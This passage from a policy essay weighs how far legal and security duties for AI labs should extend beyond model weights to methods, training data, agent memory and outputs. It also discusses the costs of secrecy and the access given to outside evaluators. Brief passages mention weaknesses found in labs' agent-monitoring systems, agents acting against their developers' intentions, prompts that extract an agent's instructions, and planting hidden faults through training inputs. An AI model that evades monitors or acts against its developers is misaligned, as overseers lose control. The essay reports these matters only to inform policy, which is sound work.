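The broadest list of assets is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard from the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a non-profit group named after the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights. By 2028 or 2029, it wants laboratories to be able to reach that level within six months of deciding to do so. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

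The draft covers the most dangerous models and any research or software that could help an adversary build comparable ones. It also covers inputs, which an attacker could use to plant a hidden fault in a model, and outputs, which an attacker could use for distillation.

The protection isn't equally strong for all of these. Under the draft, a laboratory would do its development work on a network with no outside connections. Machines with direct access to the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas within that network that run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights inside even if other defences failed. Experiments by AI models would run outside the enclaves but on the isolated network. A new method would therefore be much better protected than at an ordinary company, but it could still be shared between offices in a way that weights couldn't.

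The draft also lets a laboratory choose among building requirements from the US government's standard for secure rooms. A laboratory worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys can use a different set from one that also wants to protect its methods, so some of the physical protection for methods is optional.

The task force has developed five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, to decide who may see what. In a comment on the forum Hacker News, luiscosio, who worked on the levels, lists weights, training data, evaluation sets, agent tooling and deployment settings among the assets a laboratory would label. The label determines who can use an asset, where it can run and how closely the laboratory monitors it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the lowest level requires basic background checks and a standard confidentiality agreement. Higher levels add interviews, close monitoring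 and restrictions after an employee leaves.

This table shows how the four most detailed documents treat each asset.

| Document | Weights | Methods | Training data and environments | Agent memory | Outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2024 security plans | Yes | Yes | Not named separately | Not named | Against misuse |
| *Responsible Scaling Policy*, recommendations on theft | Yes | No | No | No | No, though other parts deal with misuse |
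| Anthropic's October 2026 roadmap | Yes | Partly, under "model training" | Partly, under "model training" | Not named | Against misuse and tampering |
| *SL5 Standard* draft | Yes | Yes, as research and software | Yes, as inputs or software | Not named, but may count as software or an output | Yes, including against distillation |

Agent memory is missing from all four, so none clearly covers the dangerous know-how that agents might collect by pooling what they learn. The sensitivity levels could help, because a laboratory could label a skill library as agent tooling, but someone would first have to notice that the library was dangerous.

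### AI laws and the EU Code

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how they prevent people inside or outside the company from altering or transferring unreleased weights without permission. The law doesn't require this for training methods, environments or agent memory.

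Developers also have to report serious safety incidents to the state, including unauthorised access to a model's weights, but only if it results in death or injury. If a thief copied a dangerous model and hadn't yet used it, the company wouldn't have to report the theft on that ground. Anthropic's (2026) legislative proposal would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical incident, which would give a government the chance to act before anyone got hurt.

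The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security promise to adequately protect their most capable models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The detailed measures focus on unreleased "parameters" (weights). They also cover insiders, but mainly as people who might take or misuse a model.

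The Code exempts a model from this promise if anyone can download a more capable one. The exemption makes sense for weights, but a company's methods may still be worth stealing when its latest model is behind. For example, a laboratory might have found a cheaper way to train models but so far tried it only on a small one.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. These laws mainly make companies explain what they do, which lets outsiders compare security practices. But a company could satisfy much of SB 53 by accurately describing quite weak protection.

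### Export controls on weights and know-how

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that placed export controls on weights for the first time. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 69 million hours to do that much computation, which would cost roughly $139 million at $2 an hour. Sending such weights to most countries would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in close allies.

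The rule didn't restrict open-weight models, and it exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. According to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, companies would also have had to secure American models they stored or trained overseas. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

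American export law can also cover know-how. If an engineer explains a controlled technique to a foreign colleague in California, the law may treat the conversation as an export to the colleague's country. But only certain techniques, destinations or recipients require a licence. The 2025 rule listed weights but added no general entry for methods of training language models.

Export control law also exempts information that its owner has published. A company that needs a licence to explain a method privately may be able to publish the same method in a paper without one. This exemption protects open science and avoids pointlessly trying to control what people already know, but it means export controls can't stop a method from spreading if its inventors want to publish it.

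China has controlled some algorithms more directly. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. A sale that included TikTok's recommendation algorithm would then need Beijing's approval. A government can therefore put a method on a control list. Officials can easily stop a corporate sale because it is large and public, but they are much less likely to notice an engineer describing a few useful training settings to a friend abroad.

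### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law protects the widest range of assets. The federal definition includes nearly any kind of business, scientific or technical information, even if no one has written it down. To qualify, the information must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights can qualify, and so can a training recipe, a grader or an agent's notes.

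The second condition gives a company a legal reason to restrict access. Suppose a laboratory leaves its best recipe in a chat channel that every contractor can read, and never asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement. If a contractor takes the recipe to a competitor, the competitor can argue that the laboratory never treated it as a secret. A laboratory that followed the lower levels of RAND's scale for methods would have a much stronger case.

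Legal protection for confidential information can also limit what outsiders learn about AI safety. Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold information even from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the company's legal right to treat it as confidential. Anthropic expects to do this rarely, and says the risk of a leak alone wouldn't justify it.

Trade-secret law has two limits that matter for non-proliferation. It allows anyone to discover the same thing independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. It also doesn't require the owner to keep the secret. A company may sue someone who leaks a dangerous method, but it may also publish the method itself, as DeepSeek did with the basic training procedure for R1.

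Model outputs don't fit the definition well, because a company that sells answers to the public can hardly claim that each one is secret. It might argue that millions of answers together reveal something about the model that no single answer does, but Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* calls this a novel legal question. The article suggests that prosecutors might do better with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, because the accused laboratories allegedly used false accounts to get around access restrictions. Under either approach, US courts would have difficulty reaching defendants in China.

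### Sanctions for distillation

For this reason, Just Security proposes sanctions that don't depend on a trial. The US government would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that can't receive American goods, software or technology without a licence. To add an organisation, the Commerce Department needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it threatens national security or foreign policy interests.

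If the laboratories continued, the president would declare an emergency over the taking of American AI capabilities. American cloud companies could then no longer rent computing power to the listed laboratories for training, and the government could sanction the individuals and account resellers involved. Finally, it would freeze the laboratories' American assets and cut them off from American business.

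These measures protect outputs only indirectly, by trying to make the penalties for copying answers outweigh the benefits. They don't make the answers harder to copy. For a laboratory that already has trouble getting chips, losing access to rented ones could be a serious penalty.

The evidence on the first step isn't very encouraging. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet its open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from only a few months earlier. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but it didn't keep the company from following the frontier closely.

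Sanctioned companies can also set up new subsidiaries, and Just Security reports that some Chinese technology companies have done this within weeks of an earlier listing. A rule that would automatically extend restrictions to subsidiaries is suspended until November 2026 as part of a trade truce. China could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals.

In May 2025, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, urged Congress to create new legal tools against deliberate distillation that breaks a company's terms of service. Such a law would make it irrelevant whether outputs are trade secrets. But it would also let companies determine what counts as a crime through their terms of service, which they can change whenever they like.

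### A recipe that leaves in someone's head

Suppose an engineer at a California laboratory has helped develop a recipe that makes training three times as efficient. She resigns, takes no files, and joins a competitor. She remembers the main steps and three alternatives that failed.

The rules about weights don't apply, because the weights file hasn't moved. The laboratory has no theft of weights to report under SB 53 and hasn't failed to do anything Anthropic recommends. If it had adopted the SL5 draft, the engineer might have known only part of the recipe and agreed to restrictions on what she could do after leaving. In California, those restrictions could limit what she disclosed but could rarely stop her from taking the job.

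Trade-secret law protects a training recipe if it is secret enough and the laboratory took reasonable measures to protect it. But an employee is allowed to take her general skills to a new job, and the line between skills and secrets is blurred. Noticing that a router has gone wrong sounds like a skill, while the exact sequence of settings that tripled efficiency sounds like a secret. If she tells her new colleagues only that a particular approach failed, she may save them months of work without giving them anything that appears in their code.

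The laboratory would also have to show that its competitor used the recipe. The competitor could reply that its own researchers came up with the same idea independently, which the law allows. Under federal law, a court can stop someone from revealing a secret, but it can't ban her from a job merely because of what she knows.

Export controls would matter only if she told certain people. She could need a licence to explain unpublished American technology to a company on the Entity List, but might not need one to explain it to an unlisted laboratory.

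### A skill library on a customer's server

In the second case, a small company uses an agent from a frontier laboratory to test its clients' software for security flaws. After a year, the agent's skill library contains 200 files. Most concern the company's own procedures, but one describes a new way to combine two minor flaws to take control of a machine. Hackers break into the company's server and copy the whole library.

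The break-in is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whatever the files contain. If the hackers had opened an ordinary account and used prompts to get the agent to repeat its instructions, the law might apply less clearly.

Trade-secret law may also apply, but it isn't obvious who could use it. The testing company could claim files based on its own work, and the laboratory could claim any skills it had supplied. If the laboratory had given the same library to 1,000 customers without requiring them to keep it confidential, its claim would be weak.

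The AI rules again don't apply. SB 53 concerns the developer's weights, which are still safe. The SL5 draft covers assets that a frontier laboratory holds, so it might cover a copy of the library on the laboratory's own network, but not an identical copy on the customer's server. American data breach notification laws mostly concern personal information, which a file about software flaws may not contain. Unless a contract requires notification, the laboratory might never learn that criminals have the dangerous skill.

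| Rule | Recipe in an engineer's memory | Skill library on a customer's server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's recommendations on theft | No | No |
| SL5 draft, if the laboratory adopts it | Yes, through compartments and confidentiality terms | No, unless the laboratory holds a copy |
| SB 53 and the EU Code | Not directly | Not directly |
| US export controls | Only for some recipients | Perhaps, but a thief won't apply for a licence |
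| Trade-secret law | Yes, if it is more than general skill | Yes, if the owner kept it secret |
| Computer-crime law | No, since she was allowed to see it | Yes |

The laws that do apply mostly punish someone or compensate the owner after the fact. That may be enough for a laboratory whose competitor has gained an unfair advantage, because a court can order the competitor to pay. It does much less for non-proliferation, because a criminal group that has learned an attack technique still knows how to use it after paying.

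### Should the duties go beyond weights?

The best reason to limit legal duties to weights is that everyone can tell what the duty covers. A company can list every copy of a weights file and everyone allowed to open it. An inspector can check the list and test the limit on outgoing data by trying to exceed it. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's replies come from a particular set of weights.

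Methods don't have such clear boundaries. A laboratory may use thousands of techniques, most of them public or trivial, and its staff may not know which will prove important. If a law required it to guard all "significant" methods, neither the laboratory nor the inspector could be sure which ones qualified, and a cautious laboratory might label almost everything secret.

A duty to guard weights also restricts access to computers more than it restricts people, so an engineer who can't download a model can still discuss her work and change employers. Guarding methods would require limiting what she says, and American courts may object to that. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999 on the grounds that source code could be protected speech. The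 court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court settled the question.

The case for extending security duties beyond weights starts with the assets that weight-only rules don't cover, such as training methods. Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that many engineers, researchers and support staff need access to these methods. A company can protect its weights perfectly and comply with a weight-only rule while leaving its most valuable training method on a shared drive that all these employees can read.

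This gap would become more serious if AI automated AI research, the main situation the SL5 draft is meant for. Anthropic's policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If computing and methods each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and doubling the rate would make it grow 81-fold. If the supply of chips still grew only threefold, methods would have to improve 27-fold. A spy who stole a year's worth of methods would then gain a 27-fold improvement instead of a threefold one, without stealing the weights of the model that found them.

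A duty to guard methods could also be practical to inspect. The law could require a laboratory to identify its most dangerous know-how, record who opens it and remove access when people leave. An inspector could check these steps without reading the methods, much as an auditor can check that a bank controls access to its vault without opening every box. The law wouldn't have to require that no method ever leaks, which nobody could prove. However, a laboratory could follow every step and still lose a method in one conversation.

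Automated research might make such a duty more practical. A model's ideas start as text on the company's servers, where the company can decide who reads them, while a person's ideas start in their head, where rules can't control them. But the central records that Anthropic wants to keep of its AI development could then contain nearly every method its models discover, in a form that is easy to copy. A law limited to weights wouldn't require anyone to guard those records.

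## What wider secrecy would cost

Even without a law requiring it, a laboratory could guard its research records, methods and agent memory as strictly as its weights. The added security would affect its researchers' work every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect high security to interfere with research more when it covers methods than when it covers only weights.

### What researchers would give up

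At ISL4, the second-highest of RAND's levels for methods, employees would have to report relationships, take compulsory holidays and rotate between duties. Irregularities are easier to spot when the person who usually does a job is away. Employees could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and the company would screen them as they left secure rooms. It would also plant false information to trace leaks, so researchers couldn't be sure everything they read was true. ISL5 would end remote work on the protected methods, and its rules would allow no exceptions, even if a critical system broke down.

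These measures were highly controversial among RAND's experts, although they agreed on most of the facts. Both sides generally accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's methods was worth the disruption. The study doesn't estimate how much the measures would slow research.

Because of AI, wider secrecy may slow research more now than it would have when RAND held its workshop in May 2025. ISL4 rules out coding assistants that run on outside servers. A frontier laboratory can run its own models internally, but an assistant confined to one compartment can't search the code in the others. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had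 between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and very tentatively attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace did double and the 80 per cent is right, giving up AI entirely would reduce it to 1.2 times the earlier rate, a slowdown of 40 per cent. Compartments would presumably cause only part of that slowdown.

Keeping information in strict compartments would also limit what agents learn from one another, and pooled experience seems to improve their skills. To guard agents' memory as closely as weights, a company would have to take it off its customers' systems, which would make it harder for customers to check and correct what their agents had learned.

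### Brundage's case for guarding weights

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025 that it is worth trying to protect the weights of the most capable models from capable states. He was responding to people who think that protecting AI from such states is either impossible or too costly to attempt. However, he expects that protecting a large share of methods would cost too much.

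Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest rival, so none could accept security that slowed its research by, say, 50 per cent. A laboratory with a four-month lead that worked at half its rival's speed would lose the lead in eight months. Its researchers might also leave for a competitor or another country. Requiring security clearances for everyone wouldn't work, because many essential staff are not American citizens. Dividing research into compartments also means that fewer people look at each problem. Brundage concludes that extreme security measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

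He is more hopeful about protecting weights because hardly anyone needs direct access to them. He compares them to the private keys behind secure internet connections, which companies manage to protect although billions of people depend on them. Governments could also share the cost of protecting weights by funding research into chips that keep a model encrypted while it runs. They could fund free, well-documented software that lets employees use a model without copying it. These tools would do little to keep methods secret, because researchers can describe them in conversation.

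Brundage also argues that methods are useful only to someone with the hardware to use them, and that hardware is easier to control. This is convincing when the attackers are criminals or terrorists, but a rival state may already have enough chips. Those who want protection against states, such as Aschenbrenner and many of RAND's experts from the intelligence world, can also reply that such security takes years to build, so a laboratory that waits until it clearly needs it will be too late.

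A rule that applied to every American laboratory would answer some of Brundage's objections, since no company would fall behind a domestic competitor by obeying it, but foreign laboratories would still gain. Brundage thinks some methods are probably worth protecting for a while, so the dispute is largely about how many methods to protect, and at what level.

### How far secrecy would have to set a rival back

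A lead over rivals is useful for safety as well as profit. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a developer who needs six months to make a powerful AI safe after finishing the rest of it. If a less careful rival is close behind, the developer can't take those six months without giving up its lead. Openness about methods makes close rivals more likely, because more developers end up near the front when everyone has the same algorithms. Bostrom considers this one of the most important arguments against such openness.

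His example gives a way to estimate how much secrecy would have to achieve. If secrecy slows a laboratory by a fraction *s* for *t* months, the laboratory loses *s* × *t* months of progress. To leave time for a safety pause, secrecy must therefore set the rival back by

*s* × *t* + length of the pause − current lead

Suppose the laboratory is four months ahead and keeps its methods strictly secret for a year.

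| Slowdown | Setback needed to keep the four-month lead | Setback needed for a six-month pause | The latter as a share of the rival's yearly progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 3.2 months | 27% |
| 25% | 3 months | 5 months | 42% |
| 50% | 6 months | 8 months | 67% |

If secrecy causes a 25 per cent slowdown, it makes the pause possible only if the rival would otherwise have got about two-fifths of its progress that year from the laboratory's leaked methods. That seems a lot for a rival with good researchers, and the estimate assumes that secrecy stops every leak. The case for secrecy is much stronger at a 10 per cent slowdown, which favours measures that cause little slowdown, such as sharing methods only with the teams that need them.

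### Safety research with fewer outsiders

Bostrom expects outside researchers to contribute more to safety than to capability. A developer soon finds out whether its system works, but can more easily fool itself about whether it is safe. Outsiders may also care more about safety, since everyone benefits from it and no company can keep all the profit. If they can't study the newest systems or learn what other laboratories have found, safety work may suffer more than other research.

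Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it doesn't reveal too much else. Laboratories can't always meet that condition by publishing their safety findings and keeping the rest secret, because one method can make models both safer and more useful. RLHF made models better at following their developers' intentions and also much more useful, so a laboratory couldn't have published the safety benefit and hidden the commercial one.

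Another answer is to give a few outsiders access. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises in 2026, in which outside researchers spent three weeks testing the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The researchers found new weaknesses at both companies, and neither company had to release its monitoring system publicly. But other laboratories with the same weaknesses can learn only what the researchers are free to publish.

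### Outside evaluators as a test

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

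Ten days later, Anthropic announced much more open terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted content. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR's other staff can't see the team's work, so the evaluators in effect have their own compartment.

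A separate project that began before this arrangement shows how much evidence secrecy can still keep from the public. METR spent August to October studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster and so worsen the risks that worried METR.

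Companies removed much less from an earlier METR project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because an evaluator can describe how an agent misbehaved without revealing how the company trained it, while any full explanation of why research is accelerating has to include methods.

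Evaluators who can't show all their evidence can still disagree with a company in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Without the full data, readers have to rely more on METR's judgment on such points.

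OpenAI's terms are narrower. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other organisations for short pilot assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these but points out that the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat and can talk only to certain people. One of them, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

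Secrecy rules also affect whether employees dare to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the firings, stricter secrecy would give employees more reason to keep quiet, because there would be more rules they could break.

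Letting evaluators in also creates some security risk. METR reported two incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several laboratories would be an attractive target, so it is reasonable to limit what each one can copy or take away.

### Knowledge in fewer hands

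Keeping methods secret would also leave knowledge of how to build advanced AI with a few companies and perhaps a few governments. Bostrom thinks openness makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave much the same reason for helping to found OpenAI.

But publishing methods wouldn't give everyone an equal share of power. Bostrom notes that once everyone has the same algorithms, who is ahead depends on computing power and data, which tend to go to people and countries that are already rich. Openness does help a small group if ordinary hardware is enough and only one idea is missing, because the group can add its own idea to everyone else's. In the world Byrnes expects, openness could therefore give great power to a few unknown people.

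Bostrom also expects a small number of developers to find it easier to agree on limits. This helps only if somebody can hold those developers to account, so the evaluators' access matters more as secrecy increases.

### Preparing for spread instead

The alternative to much stricter secrecy is to accept that most methods will spread and to use the time before they do to prepare defenses. If the leading developers encounter a new danger first, as Pilz and colleagues expect, they can warn defenders, who can fix vulnerable software, improve screening for outbreaks or stockpile protective equipment.

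To prepare, defenders need to know what a model can do, but they don't need to know how it was trained. Bostrom makes a similar distinction when he writes that openness about capabilities helps societies prepare. A laboratory could therefore guard a method and still tell health authorities or software companies what its newest model can do. Public information can lag behind a laboratory's newest models. According to Infobae, Anthropic's published estimate of its acceleration was 1.7-fold, while METR estimated 1.9-fold once it included unreleased models.

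Secrecy that also hides capabilities wastes much of the time it buys:

preparation time gained = extra months before the method spreads − months by which defenders start later

Suppose a method would normally spread after four months, and secrecy extends this to ten. Defenders gain six months to prepare if the laboratory warns them at once, but only one if they hear about the danger five months later than they otherwise would have.

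How much delay is worth seeking depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. If a method would spread in four months without wider secrecy, software companies that need three months to fix the flaws a new model can find would finish in time, and secrecy would add nothing. If they need nine months, secrecy has to delay the spread by five. A new vaccine might take three years, so six extra months would shorten the unprotected period from 32 months to 26. That could still save many lives, but a programme that got the vaccine ready a year sooner would shorten the period by twice as much, and it would still help after the method leaked.

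Preparation does not help against a danger that nobody can defend against. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to protect against, and expects that in a world with many independent actors, somebody would eventually release it. Secrecy about methods can only postpone a danger of this kind. The months gained would have to be used to agree on who may build AI systems that pose it and how to enforce that agreement.
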